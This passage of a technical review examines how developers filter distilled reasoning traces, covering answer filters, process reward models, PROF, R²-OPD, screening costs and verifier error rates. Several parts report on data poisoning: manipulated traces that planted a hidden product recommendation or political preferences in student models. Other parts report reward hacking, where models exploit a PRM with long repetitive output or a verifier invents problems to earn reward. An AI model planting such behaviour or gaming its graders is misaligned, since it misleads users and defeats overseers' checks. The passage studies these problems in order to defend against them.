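For OpenThoughts3, the project's later dataset, Guha and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. They generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and sampled 31,600 from what remained. They compared this sample with two controls, a random 31,600 answers and the full 63,200. The student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the table gives its average score over the eight benchmarks after training on each subject's data.

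| Filter | Code data | Mathematics data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200) | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Shortest answers | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Longest answers | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| Simple text classifier (fastText) | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
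| No long paragraphs | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |

Compared with choosing a random half, filtering with a GPT model as verifier raised the student's score by 0.9 points on code but lowered it by 1.6 on mathematics and 0.9 on science. Only the mathematics loss is more than two standard errors from zero. The rule against long paragraphs, which resembles one of DeepSeek's readability filters, gave by far the worst results on code.

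On code, every filter except the paragraph rule beat the random half, which was the same size, and the classifier beat it by 2.5 points. But no filter beat the full set by more than 0.1 points. The best filters roughly made up for the loss of half the data, which gives a developer who has already paid for all 63,200 answers no reason to discard any.

The comparison with the full set may not isolate the effect of size, because the paper's general training rules also set a larger batch and a higher learning rate for sets of more than 31,600 examples. The filtered sets are the same size but may differ in difficulty, since a verifier can accept more answers to easy questions. None of the filters is a PRM, so the experiment doesn't directly test step scores.

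A second comparison with training sets of equal size had a similar result. GPT-4o-mini wrote unit tests for the Python answers in a pool of 45,000, and the team trained one student on 16,000 examples after removing answers that failed and another on a random 16,000. The student trained on filtered data scored 36.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while the other scored 38.5. The filtered student also did worse on two other programming benchmarks. The comparison again did not control for difficulty, and GPT-4o-mini may have written some faulty tests, which would have removed good answers.

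Choosing questions made more difference than choosing answers. Keeping the mathematics questions to which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the longest responses raised the student's average to 41.9, compared with 35.2 for the same number of random questions. For code, keeping the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest raised the average from 39.7 to 43.0. A filter that rejects long traces, as the minimum rule does, would partly undo the selection by response length, which helped the student most.

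Because of these results, the team applied no answer filter to OpenThoughts3's 1.2 million examples. The 7B student trained on them beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points over twelve benchmarks, although DeepSeek had filtered its training data. The two datasets also differ in teacher, questions and size, so the result shows that a student can be strong without verified traces but doesn't show whether verification would have made it stronger.

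### Removing long traces and self-correction

Guha and colleagues measured the effect of discarding long traces. They started with 12,000 traces averaging 11,593 tokens and removed every trace above a length limit.

| Traces kept | Average length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,593 | 34.0 | 84.0 |
| Up to 8,192 tokens | 4,775 | 22.0 | 79.6 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 2,305 | 18.3 | 74.6 |
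| Up to 2,048 tokens | 1,343 | 16.7 | 70.2 |

The sets with shorter traces also contain fewer traces and probably easier problems, so the table can't show which of these three changes lowered the student's performance. A PRM filter that rejects many long traces would make all three changes at once.

The team also tried to remove self-reflection from the traces while keeping all 12,000 examples and the same problems. They describe this as deleting keywords such as "wait" and "but wait". The student's score fell to 5.0 on AIME 2024 and 61.8 on MATH500. However, the average trace shrank to 328 tokens. Deleting a few keywords could not have done that, so the procedure must have removed nearly all of the working. The student evidently needed long working, but the test doesn't show whether it needed the false starts.

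### Why ordinary PRMs misrank raw traces

If checking final answers does little to help the student, scoring the steps might help more. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used PRMs to select training traces and found that the usual PRMs are poorly suited to the task. Developers had trained them on written solutions, in which each step follows from the last, but raw traces branch, return to earlier steps and leave some lines of thought unfinished.

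One of their examples asks for the percentage error in the energy stored by two capacitors in series. The trace mentions an earlier use of the formula for a parallel circuit and corrects the mistake. It then calculates the error in the combined capacitance as 4.33 picofarads with the standard method for independent errors, and as 6 with the standard method for the worst case. It continues with 6, and the written solution contains only the second method. A PRM trained on such solutions has little basis for scoring a trace with two values for one quantity.

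In a larger test, Zou and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B score traces that DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model had written for the same 1,000 problems. Each trace's score was the mean of its paragraph scores. DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher on average, but the two sets overlapped heavily. The scores separated more clearly when the PRM scored only the written solutions that followed the traces.

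A grader could tell two teachers' traces apart by style alone, without recognising sound reasoning. Still, students seem to learn different things from the two teachers. Guha and colleagues compared students trained on the same 1,000 questions with traces from each teacher. The student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored higher on MATH500 (95.4 against 93.0) and GPQA (63.6 against 59.6).

### How ReasonFlux-PRM scores a trace

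Zou and colleagues trained their own PRM, ReasonFlux-PRM, on raw traces paired with the written solutions that followed them. The target score for each step combines three measures:

- alignment, the similarity in meaning between the step and the corresponding step of the written solution;
- quality, a GPT-4o judge's score for the step's soundness in context;
- coherence, which is high if the step is closer in meaning to the previous step than to steps from unrelated traces.

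Only quality tests whether the step is correct. The combined score is a weighted sum in which larger values get larger weights:

$$r_t^{\text{step}}=\sum_k w_k r_t^k,\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{r_t^k}}{\sum_j e^{r_t^j}}$$

If a step scores 0.8 for alignment, 0.8 for coherence and 0.2 for quality, the weights are 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, and the step's target is 0.67. The step gets a fairly good score because it is on topic, as plausible errors usually are, even though the judge considered it unsound.

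The whole trace also gets a score. GPT-4o summarises its strategy as a list of steps, and a smaller model follows the list in five attempts at the same problem. The score is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. Unlike a score for a single step, it tests whether the strategy is usable. However, it has the same weakness as a Monte Carlo label, because a wrong method can still reach the right answer.

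Zou and colleagues select training data using the mean of the predicted step scores plus α times the predicted whole-trace score. The whole-trace score seems to matter, since the student scored 81.2 on MATH500 with α at 0.1 and 84.8 with α at 1.

The paper prints step scores for one problem, which asks for the largest value of (a + 1/b)(1/b − a) when a is between −6 and −2 and b is between 3 and 5. The expression simplifies to −a² + 1/b². One trace minimises −a² where it should maximise it. The PRM located this error well, as the trace's scores drop from 0.895 to 0.297 at that step and stay low.

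The other response reaches the right answer, −35/9, but its written solution falsely states that b² is smallest when b is largest in absolute value, then takes b = 3, the smallest value. The PRM scored this step 0.667, well below its neighbours. But it scored a step in the first trace only 0.503, even though that step reaches a correct range for −a² by a slightly loose argument. A threshold that rejects the false step would therefore also reject the correct range. Averaging the scores nearly hides the false step, since the nine steps of the written solution still have a mean of 0.95.

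### Students trained on selected traces

For the main comparison, Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on different sets of 1,000 traces. One set was the human-curated s1, and they used the other PRMs to select sets from the 59,000 Gemini traces that s1 was drawn from.

| Traces chosen by | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
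| Math-Shepherd | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same, scoring written solutions only | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Human curation | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

The AIME scores are too coarse for fine comparisons. The paper lists 30 problems for 2024 and 15 for 2025, so one problem is worth 3.3 points in 2024 and 6.7 in 2025. ReasonFlux-PRM's lead over human curation on AIME 2024 is only two problems. Its six-point lead on MATH500 is more convincing because it is about two and a half standard errors.

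Zou and colleagues stress that the older PRMs did worse than human curation, but a developer is more likely to be choosing between a PRM and no filter. Compared with random selection, Qwen's PRMs raised the MATH500 score by 4.8 and 8.6 points. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on Monte Carlo labels, made no useful difference.

All the sets are the same size, but the paper doesn't report matching them for difficulty or subject. The pool includes science as well as mathematics, and a mathematical PRM may score mathematical traces higher. Its selections would then contain more mathematics, which would help the student on MATH500. This can't fully explain the gains, because Qwen's selections also did better than random ones on GPQA, a science test.

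A more serious problem is that ReasonFlux-PRM and the other PRMs may have filtered different datasets. According to one appendix, the 1,000 traces ReasonFlux-PRM selected came from OpenThoughts-114K, but according to another passage, they came from the 59,000 Gemini traces. If the appendix is right, ReasonFlux-PRM selected from DeepSeek-R1's traces, most of which had verified answers, while the other PRMs selected from Gemini's. Part of ReasonFlux-PRM's lead would then come from the difference in teacher models. This problem doesn't affect the comparisons among the older PRMs and random selection.

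The paper also reports that training on the 1,000 selected traces beat training on all 59,000 by a substantial margin on MATH500, the opposite of what happened with OpenThoughts3. If the pools differ, that comparison has the same flaw. The selection also keeps only the top 1.7% of traces, so it tests whether a PRM can recognise unusually good material. These results are weak evidence about a filter that drops the worst fifth, which needs to be accurate at the low end of the range.

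### Filtering a model's own attempts

PROF, the filter in *Beyond Correctness*, controls for difficulty better because it chooses between responses to the same problem. It is used in reinforcement learning rather than distillation, so the model trains on its own traces. The underlying training method, GRPO, samples several responses to a problem and rewards each relative to the others. PROF samples eight responses and trains on four of them.

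Let r_o be 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. For a response with H steps, each with a PRM score r_h, the ranking score is

$$r^{\text{pro}}=\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}(H=1\text{ or }H\geq 30)\right]r_o$$

PROF ranks right and wrong answers separately and keeps the highest-scoring answers in each group. Because r_o is negative for a wrong answer, it keeps right answers with high step scores and wrong answers with low ones. It also balances the groups where it can, so from six right answers and two wrong ones, it keeps two of each. The penalty λ is 10, enough to put any right answer with 30 or more steps at the bottom of its group. That would be a poor rule for raw traces, because many of them have more than 30 steps.

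| Starting model | GRPO | PRM score added to reward | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 23.9 |

These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. All three methods train on four responses per problem, but PROF samples eight and plain GRPO only four, so PROF uses more compute. A control that balanced right and wrong answers in the same way but chose at random within each group did only slightly better than plain GRPO, so most of PROF's gain on the Qwen models seems to come from the PRM's ranking.

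Using the PRM only to choose responses also worked better than adding its score to the reward, which led the 7B model to write longer, repetitive responses that the PRM scored highly. PROF is also vulnerable to this problem. As the number of sampled responses rose to 16 with four still kept, accuracy improved and then declined, which the paper attributes partly to the PRM's growing influence. The Llama model, which differs more from the PRM's training data, scored 25.4 when only the right answers were filtered and 22.7 when only the wrong ones were.

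Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reasoning flawed in 30.1% of the correct responses that PROF discarded, so most of these discards were false alarms by that judge's standard. To tell how well the PRM separates flawed from sound reasoning, we would also need the rate among the correct responses PROF kept. False alarms matter less here than in a fixed dataset, because the model can generate more responses.

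Some evidence suggests that PROF improved the steps as well as the answers. On problems that both models solved, continuations from PROF's intermediate steps succeeded more often than those from GRPO's. A judge also preferred PROF's responses for being more complete and detailed, which does not mean they were more correct.

### Filtering the teacher's feedback by progress

In *on-policy* distillation, the student writes the trace and is trained to reduce how far each token departs from what the teacher would write, as measured by the teacher's probabilities. Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that this can penalise useful reasoning just because the teacher would have worded it differently. Their method, R²-OPD, removes feedback from the parts of a trace where this seems to happen.

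It divides the trace at words that signal reflection, then samples continuations from each boundary to estimate the student's chance of solving the problem. If Ŝ_m is the estimate after segment m, that segment's progress is

$$PR_m=\hat S_m-\hat S_{m-1}$$

Each estimate is noisy, so the method merges neighbouring segments whose progress has the same sign. When their progress is summed, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving only the errors at the two ends. The method then ranks the merged segments by progress and compares neighbours in the ranking. The two signals conflict if the segment with more progress also has the larger average difference from the teacher. The method excludes the segments with the worst conflicts from the feedback.

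In one example, about a triangle with two sides of 5 and a base of 8, a segment that reaches the right answer has a progress of +0.125 and differs from the teacher by 0.114. A later segment, in which the student wonders whether the triangle has sides of 5, 8 and 8, has a progress of −0.125 but differs from the teacher by only 0.049. Ordinary on-policy distillation therefore penalises the useful segment more than twice as strongly as the misleading one.

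Yang and colleagues report that R²-OPD consistently improves on standard on-policy distillation. It removes feedback on parts of responses but keeps the problems, so both methods can use the same ones. This avoids the shift towards easy problems that dropping whole traces can cause, but it doesn't equalise the amount of feedback. Progress, like a Monte Carlo label, measures the chance of success rather than correctness.

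### How much accuracy a step filter could add

The OpenThoughts results suggest that students can tolerate many wrong traces, plausibly because most of a wrong trace is still sound. If one section in sixteen contains the error, the other fifteen can teach the student how to set up a problem and check a result. But Guha and colleagues don't report what share of their unfiltered traces had flawed steps, so it is unknown how many a student can tolerate.

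A rough calculation shows why a modest benefit from filtering would be hard to detect. In the answer-filtering experiment, students trained on a random half of the data scored 0.3 to 2.4 points lower than those trained on the full set, depending on the subject. If each halving lowers the score by the same amount, discarding 20% of the traces at random would lower it by log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, times that amount, which is 0.1 to 0.8 points. A filter that discards 20% would be worthwhile if the better quality of the remaining traces raised the score by slightly more than this. But the standard error of the difference between two of these students is about 0.6 points, so a net gain of less than about 1.2 points could be noise. The experiment makes a large benefit from those answer filters unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a benefit of one point.

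Benchmark accuracy may also understate a step filter's effect, because these tests grade only final answers. A student that has learned to divide by x without checking for zero will get wrong answers only on problems where x can be zero. Measuring the filter's effect on such habits would require grading the student's steps, with a grader that doesn't miss the same errors as the filter.

Planted behaviour in a student cannot be detected from its accuracy. The student that Chaudhari and colleagues trained to recommend a privacy service also improved at mathematics. Ordinary errors differ from trace to trace, so their effects on the student may partly cancel out, but an attacker can repeat the same message in every manipulated trace.

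## Screening a whole corpus: cost and reported practice

Filtering may improve a student by only about a point, so its cost matters. A corpus of 1.2 million traces, the size of OpenThoughts3, has 12 billion tokens if the traces average 10,000 tokens each. That length is an assumption, but one set of traces that Guha and colleagues trained on averaged 11,593 tokens. Screening the whole corpus with a small PRM can cost a few hundred dollars. Screening it with a judge costs tens of thousands of dollars with one call per trace, and can cost more than a million with one call per step.

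### One pass with a PRM

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. For a PRM with 7 billion parameters that reads each trace once, the total is

$$2\times(7\times10^{9})\times(12\times10^{9})\approx1.7\times10^{20}$$

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes this in 117 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs $350. A PRM with 72 billion parameters needs 1,200 GPU-hours, or $3,600.

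The estimate leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all earlier ones, which takes more compute as traces get longer. For a model with 28 layers and a width of 3,584, typical for models of this size, attention adds about 14% to the estimate for a 10,000-token trace. The estimate also assumes that a whole trace fits into the PRM's input. If it doesn't, the developer has to split it, and the PRM scores later steps without the earlier ones.

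Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 7-billion-parameter student on the same corpus for one pass takes three times as much compute as the small PRM's pass. Compute is therefore a weak reason to avoid a PRM of this size, and the PRM's error rates on long traces are a much better one.

### One call per trace to a judge

A hosted judge charges separately for the tokens it reads and the tokens it writes. For M traces of L tokens, with W tokens written about each, the cost is

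$$K = M\,(L\,p_{\text{in}} + W\,p_{\text{out}})$$

The table assumes that p_in is $2 and p_out is $10 per million tokens. Prices differ between models and change often, so a developer should put current ones into the formula.

| Grader | Tokens read (billions) | Tokens written (billions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, 7 billion parameters | 12 | none | $350 |
| PRM, 72 billion parameters | 12 | none | $3,600 |
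| Judge, one call, 2,000 tokens written | 12 | 2.4 | $48,000 |
| Judge, one call, 10,000 tokens written | 12 | 12 | $144,000 |
| Judge, 100 calls per trace | 606 | 2.4 | $1.24 million |
| Judge, 100 calls per trace, with caching | 606 | 2.4 | $167,000 |

In the standard case, the judge makes one call per trace and writes 2,000 tokens. This costs 4 cents per trace, half for reading and half for writing. Including 500 tokens of instructions in each call would add $1,200 to the cost of screening the corpus. A trace with 100 steps gets only 20 written tokens per step, enough for a verdict and a short reason. Khalifa and colleagues found that ThinkPRM generated 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when checking much shorter solutions, so a judge that reasons at length could easily reach the 10,000 tokens in the next row.

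Published compute figures give a rough check on the output price. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for any one token, and the run generated 2.31 billion tokens in about 4,785 GPU-hours. At that rate, 2.4 billion tokens of verdicts would take about 5,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU-hour, that would cost $25,000, close to the $24,000 in the standard case.

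Generating the traces at the same output price costs $120,000, so judging them adds 40%. But judging costs about 46 times as much as one pass of training a 7-billion-parameter student, so it makes sense to test the filter before paying to judge the whole corpus. Judging 63,200 answers, the number in Guha and colleagues' comparison of answer filters, would cost about $2,500.

### Separate calls and caching

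Grading each step in a separate call costs more because every call repeats the earlier steps. For a trace with n steps of equal length, the total text read is (n + 1)/2 times the length of the trace. With 100 steps, that is 50.5 times, which raises the reading cost from $24,000 to $1.21 million.

Caching removes most of this. The service stores its processing of a text and reuses it when the next call begins with the same text, usually at a lower price. If reused tokens cost a share c of the normal price, the multiplier becomes

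$$1+\frac{c\,(n-1)}{2}$$

With c at 10%, it is 5.95, and reading costs $143,000. The judge still gets the same text, so caching shouldn't make its verdicts worse. For caching to work, though, the developer has to put the instructions and the question first, in identical words each time, and make the calls for one trace in succession, before the stored text expires.

Caching does nothing for the output. If the judge writes 200 tokens about each step instead of 20, writing alone costs $240,000.

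### How long the calls take

Foerster and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge, which caught between 64% and 99% of manipulated traces but also flagged 44% of honest ones. Each call took 45 seconds on average, so judging 420 traces one at a time took more than five hours. Times ranged from 29 seconds per trace for the crudest manipulation to 57 for one of the subtler ones. Honest traces took 55 seconds each, so a corpus made up mostly of honest traces would take longer per trace than the 45-second average suggests.

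At 45 seconds each, the 114,000 traces of the first OpenThoughts set would take 59 days to screen in sequence. Foerster and colleagues consider the method impractical for industrial datasets, but the calls don't depend on each other, so running 100 at once would cut the time to 14 hours. With 1,000 at once, 1.2 million traces would take 15 hours. Running calls in parallel doesn't lower the bill, though, and Foerster and colleagues also question whether so much computation is justified when detection varies with the type of problem.

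### Cheaper ways to screen

Some services charge less for work they can finish at any time within a day or so. If this batch price is half the normal one, the cost of the standard case drops to $24,000. The delay rarely matters to a developer who is filtering a dataset. However, the service may run the calls in a batch in any order, which can prevent caching between them.

A developer can also judge only a random sample. For 2,000 traces this costs $80. The share that the judge flags, q, includes false alarms and leaves out missed flaws, but with a known catch rate C and false-alarm rate F, the true share of flawed traces is

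$$\pi=\frac{q-F}{C-F}$$

If the judge catches 60% of flawed traces, wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and flags 15% of the sample overall, then 10% of the traces are flawed. Sampling can show that one teacher or one source of problems is bad enough to drop, but it doesn't identify the flawed traces outside the sample. It is also likely to miss rare manipulation. If an attacker has planted 120 traces among the 1.2 million, a sample of 2,000 has only an 18% chance of including any of them.

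Another way to reduce screening costs is to read only the beginning of each trace. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) calls extensive filtering by language models very expensive and often suboptimal, and proposes eliminating uninformative traces early instead. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) cites a finding by Jin and colleagues that a model's loss on the first 100 to 1,000 tokens, tracked during fine-tuning, is a useful signal of the whole trace's quality, but objects that obtaining this signal first requires training on a large corpus of complete traces.

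Judging traces before the teacher finishes them would also reduce the cost of generation. A developer who starts 2.4 million traces averaging 10,000 tokens, but stops half of them after 1,000, generates 13.2 billion tokens instead of 24 billion. But these methods select traces that teach well, usually difficult and varied ones, and a grader that reads only the first 1,000 tokens cannot find an error at token 6,000.

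### A cheap grader before an expensive one

In staged grading, a cheap grader reads every trace and passes only the doubtful ones to an expensive one. Error rates from Hard2Verify allow a rough estimate of the saving. On its written proofs, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM had a catch rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 44%, while GPT-5 had rates of 94% and 14%. Suppose that 20% of the corpus is flawed, the two graders' errors are independent, and the filter drops a trace only if both flag it. GPT-5 would then read about 51% of the traces, and the filter would drop about 73% of the flawed traces and 6% of the sound ones.

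| | GPT-5 alone | PRM, then GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces the judge reads | 100% | 51% |
| Cost | $48,000 | $28,000 |
| Catch rate | 94% | 73% |
| False-alarm rate | 14% | 6% |
| Flawed share afterwards | 1.8% | 6.6% |

The saving is modest because the PRM flags half the corpus. The catch rate falls because flawed traces that the PRM passes never reach the judge, and those traces are likely to contain the plausible errors that matter most. In return, the developer loses fewer good traces. Sending the judge a random 1% of the traces that the PRM passed would cost about $240 more and let the developer estimate how many flawed traces the PRM misses.

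The developer could save more by dropping the lowest-scoring traces without running the judge on them, but this would also discard correct traces that the PRM had wrongly flagged. Both kinds of loss would probably be larger on raw traces, where PRMs do worse than on written proofs.

### The price of labels

The sampling and staging formulas need a catch rate and a false-alarm rate, and measuring those requires labelled traces. Human annotation for DeltaBench cost about $15 per trace. At that price, labelling the whole corpus would cost $18 million, but labelling 500 traces would cost only $7,500. Proofs take longer, and 500 solutions would require 1,275 hours of expert time at the Hard2Verify pace of 90 minutes to grade each solution and 63 minutes to review it.

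Monte Carlo labeling requires no experts, but the compute it uses rises steeply with solution length. With N continuations from each of n equal steps, the completer generates N(n − 1)/2 times as many tokens as the solution contains. For eight continuations, that is 36 times the length of a ten-step solution and 396 times the length of a 100-step trace. Labeling a 100-step trace of 10,000 tokens would therefore take about 4 million generated tokens. Developers thus have a strong reason to train PRMs on short solutions, even though such PRMs are poorly suited to raw traces.

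### Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes training reward models on both outcomes and individual steps, then using them to remove training data with invalid reasoning. For harder problems, Meta also used the step-level models to guide a tree search for valid solutions. Llama 3 predates the spread of long raw traces, so these filters mostly graded shorter, tidier reasoning.

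DeepSeek tried PRMs in reinforcement learning and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives several reasons:

- it is hard to define a step in general reasoning;
- it is hard to determine whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and manual ones don't scale;
- the trained model learns to exploit the PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more compute and complicates the process.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that PRMs can rank finished responses or guide a search, but that the benefit was too small for the extra compute in large-scale training. It gives three reasons: steps are hard to define, their correctness is hard to judge, and a model trained against a PRM can learn to exploit it. The third reason hardly applies to a one-off filter, because the teacher has already written the traces and can't adapt to the grader. The first two apply fully. DeepSeek's filters for its distillation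 data did not check individual steps.

### A verifier and a check on the verifier

DeepSeek returned to grading the reasoning itself when it moved on to proofs, where there is often no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs for training. If the experts gave a proof s and the verifier gave it s′, the verifier earned a reward of

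$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

provided that its output had the right format. A verifier could therefore earn the full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a problem and giving the right score.

To close the gap, the team trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They added its rating as another factor in the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier gave those ratings, so part of the rise may only reflect that the verifier learned to write analyses the meta-verifier rates highly. The verifier's accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same, so a filter that uses only the score would not have benefited from this change.

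The meta-verifier is more useful for labelling new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and a majority has to confirm the problem.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a 1. Any remaining proofs go to experts or out of the dataset.

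Suppose k is 2 and four of eight analyses report a problem, three of them with a score of 0. The proof gets a 0 if the meta-verifier confirms two of those three, but stays unlabelled if it confirms only one. A simple majority vote of the eight would be tied. Under this procedure, a problem can count even if few analyses find it, and the second check reduces the false alarms this would otherwise cause.

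This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say that its labels aligned well with expert judgements, but they give no figure. An error that all n analyses miss still gets a label of 1, which trains the next verifier to accept it. With m at 4, the example takes 24 calls instead of one, so screening the 1.2 million traces would cost more than $1 million at the prices above.

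### What recent technical reports describe

Many of the filters in recent reports are simple programs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the data for an NVIDIA model trained on more than 18 million samples. The filters discard malformed examples and highly repetitive traces. They also search for phrases such as "our nation" and "our values", because some teachers had written traces that favoured particular political entities. This search takes almost no compute and removes open statements, but it would miss the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted, since those replies rarely expressed them openly.

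*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a dataset of 871,000 samples and 7.23 billion tokens, about 8,300 tokens per sample. Running a judge over a corpus of this size would cost about $32,000 at the assumed prices. The paper's model-based filter instead checks for unnatural mixing of languages, after rules have removed repetition, harmful content and personal information.

Length can also serve as a filter. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA removed reasoning responses of fewer than 5,000 tokens to concentrate on developed, multi-step reasoning. This favours long traces, whereas the minimum rule penalises them, and it is consistent with the poor results that Guha and colleagues got from short traces. The length limit also removes correct traces that are merely concise, which is a drawback here because NVIDIA reports that its new main teacher, Kimi K3, reasons more concisely than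 the previous one.

Other developers have a judge grade the whole trace. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) mentions a judge that checked science samples for format and reasoning quality, but gives no threshold or error rate. NVIDIA could rely more on tests for its programming data. It compiled candidate GPU programs, checked their numerical results and kept the fastest valid one.

*LegalOne* (2026), on a family of models for legal reasoning, describes grading samples in stages, first with rules that take little compute and then with a judge. The judge scores each sample from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including logical validity, and the filter drops samples that score below 7 on any of them. This applies the minimum rule to qualities instead of steps, and false alarms add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly scores 5% of good samples below 7 on each of four qualities, and these errors are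 independent, the filter loses about 19% of the good samples.

The Japanese LLM-jp project used gpt-oss-120b both to write the reasoning and to grade it. Evidence from DeltaBench and Hard2Verify on self-grading is mixed. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the judge rated accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality on five-point scales. Only the accuracy scale directly measures correctness, and a fluent, detailed trace with a plausible error could score well on the other four.

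*ReThinker* (2026) describes a more specific check. After a judge verifies the final answers, a filter removes traces whose reasoning contradicts the output. It might catch the drifting traces in Foerster and colleagues' attack, but it would not catch a wrong step that leads to the stated answer.

Few of these reports measure how filtering affected the trained model, but *ZGCM-1* (2026) does. Its developers filtered a pool of general and agentic training data with rules, then had a model calibrated against human annotations grade the rest for educational value, logical soundness and other qualities. Removing about half of the candidates gave better results overall than training on everything, though not on every benchmark.

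That differs from OpenThoughts3, where no answer filter clearly beat the full set. The starting data is one likely reason. The *ZGCM-1* pool combined 4.9 million examples from public datasets and newly distilled traces, so it may have contained much more poor data than a set of answers from one strong teacher. The comparison tests the rules and the grader together, so it doesn't show how much the grader contributed.

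### A rare set of published error rates

Moshkov and colleagues also built a training corpus of 414,890 examples on 15,818 proof problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote proofs of up to 400,000 tokens, and problems without a full solution went through up to three rounds of revision based on a verifier's criticism. A filter then removed outputs that were incomplete, malformed or had reached the length limit. It kept proofs that included both a solution and the model's self-evaluation, whether or not the proof was correct. More than half of the corpus consists of verifications, so the trained model learns to grade proofs as well as write them.

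The team published error rates for the verifiers in its competition system. Three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra (the general release, one with extra supervised fine-tuning, and one with extra reinforcement learning) each judged 300 proofs eight times. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the reference grades. The last two columns below apply the published rates to a corpus in which 20% of the proofs are flawed.

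| Rule for accepting a proof | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share of corpus kept | Flawed share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release, 8 of 8 votes | 68% | 23% | 68% | 9.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, 8 of 8 | 88% | 64% | 31% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 of 8 | 96% | 69% | 26% | 3.5% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 99% | 81% | 15% | 1.4% |
| Both specialists, 12 of 16 | 75% | 31% | 60% | 8.4% |

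The team chose the fourth rule because a wrongly accepted proof ends the search on that problem, while a wrongly rejected one can still be revised. A corpus filter doesn't revise what it rejects, so under this rule it would discard four in five good proofs. Relaxing the rule to 14 of 16 votes lowered the share of good proofs rejected to 59%, but it also let in one more bad proof for each good proof it recovered.

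The team picked difficult proofs that mostly had high scores, so these rates don't describe an ordinary corpus. The 99% is based on only two flawed proofs that got through. One had a minor formal gap. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion, but all 24 votes from the three versions gave it full marks, so no voting rule would have caught it.

At the Olympiad, both the verifiers and the jury overrated the system's proofs for two problems. The official graders gave the system one point out of seven on each. Some of the proofs counted as sound in the table may therefore be flawed.

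### The figures that reports leave out

Papers that describe a filter typically name the judge and the qualities it graded, and sometimes give a threshold. They usually omit the catch rate, the false-alarm rate, and the number of traces removed at each stage. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether the filter removes most flawed traces or mainly shrinks the dataset.

A developer could estimate a filter's catch rate and false-alarm rate by having experts check random samples of the dropped and kept traces. Suppose the filter dropped 20% of the corpus, and the experts find flaws in 60% of the dropped sample and 10% of the kept sample. Flawed traces that were dropped then make up 12% of the corpus (0.2 × 0.6), and flawed traces that were kept make up 8% (0.8 × 0.1), so the catch rate is 12/20, or 60%. Good traces make up the other 80% of the corpus. The filter dropped good traces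 amounting to 8% of the corpus, so the false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%.

With 300 traces in each sample, the 10% figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. That error alone means the catch rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 69%. Checking all 600 traces at the DeltaBench price of $15 each costs $9,000, less than a fifth of the judge's cost in the standard case.
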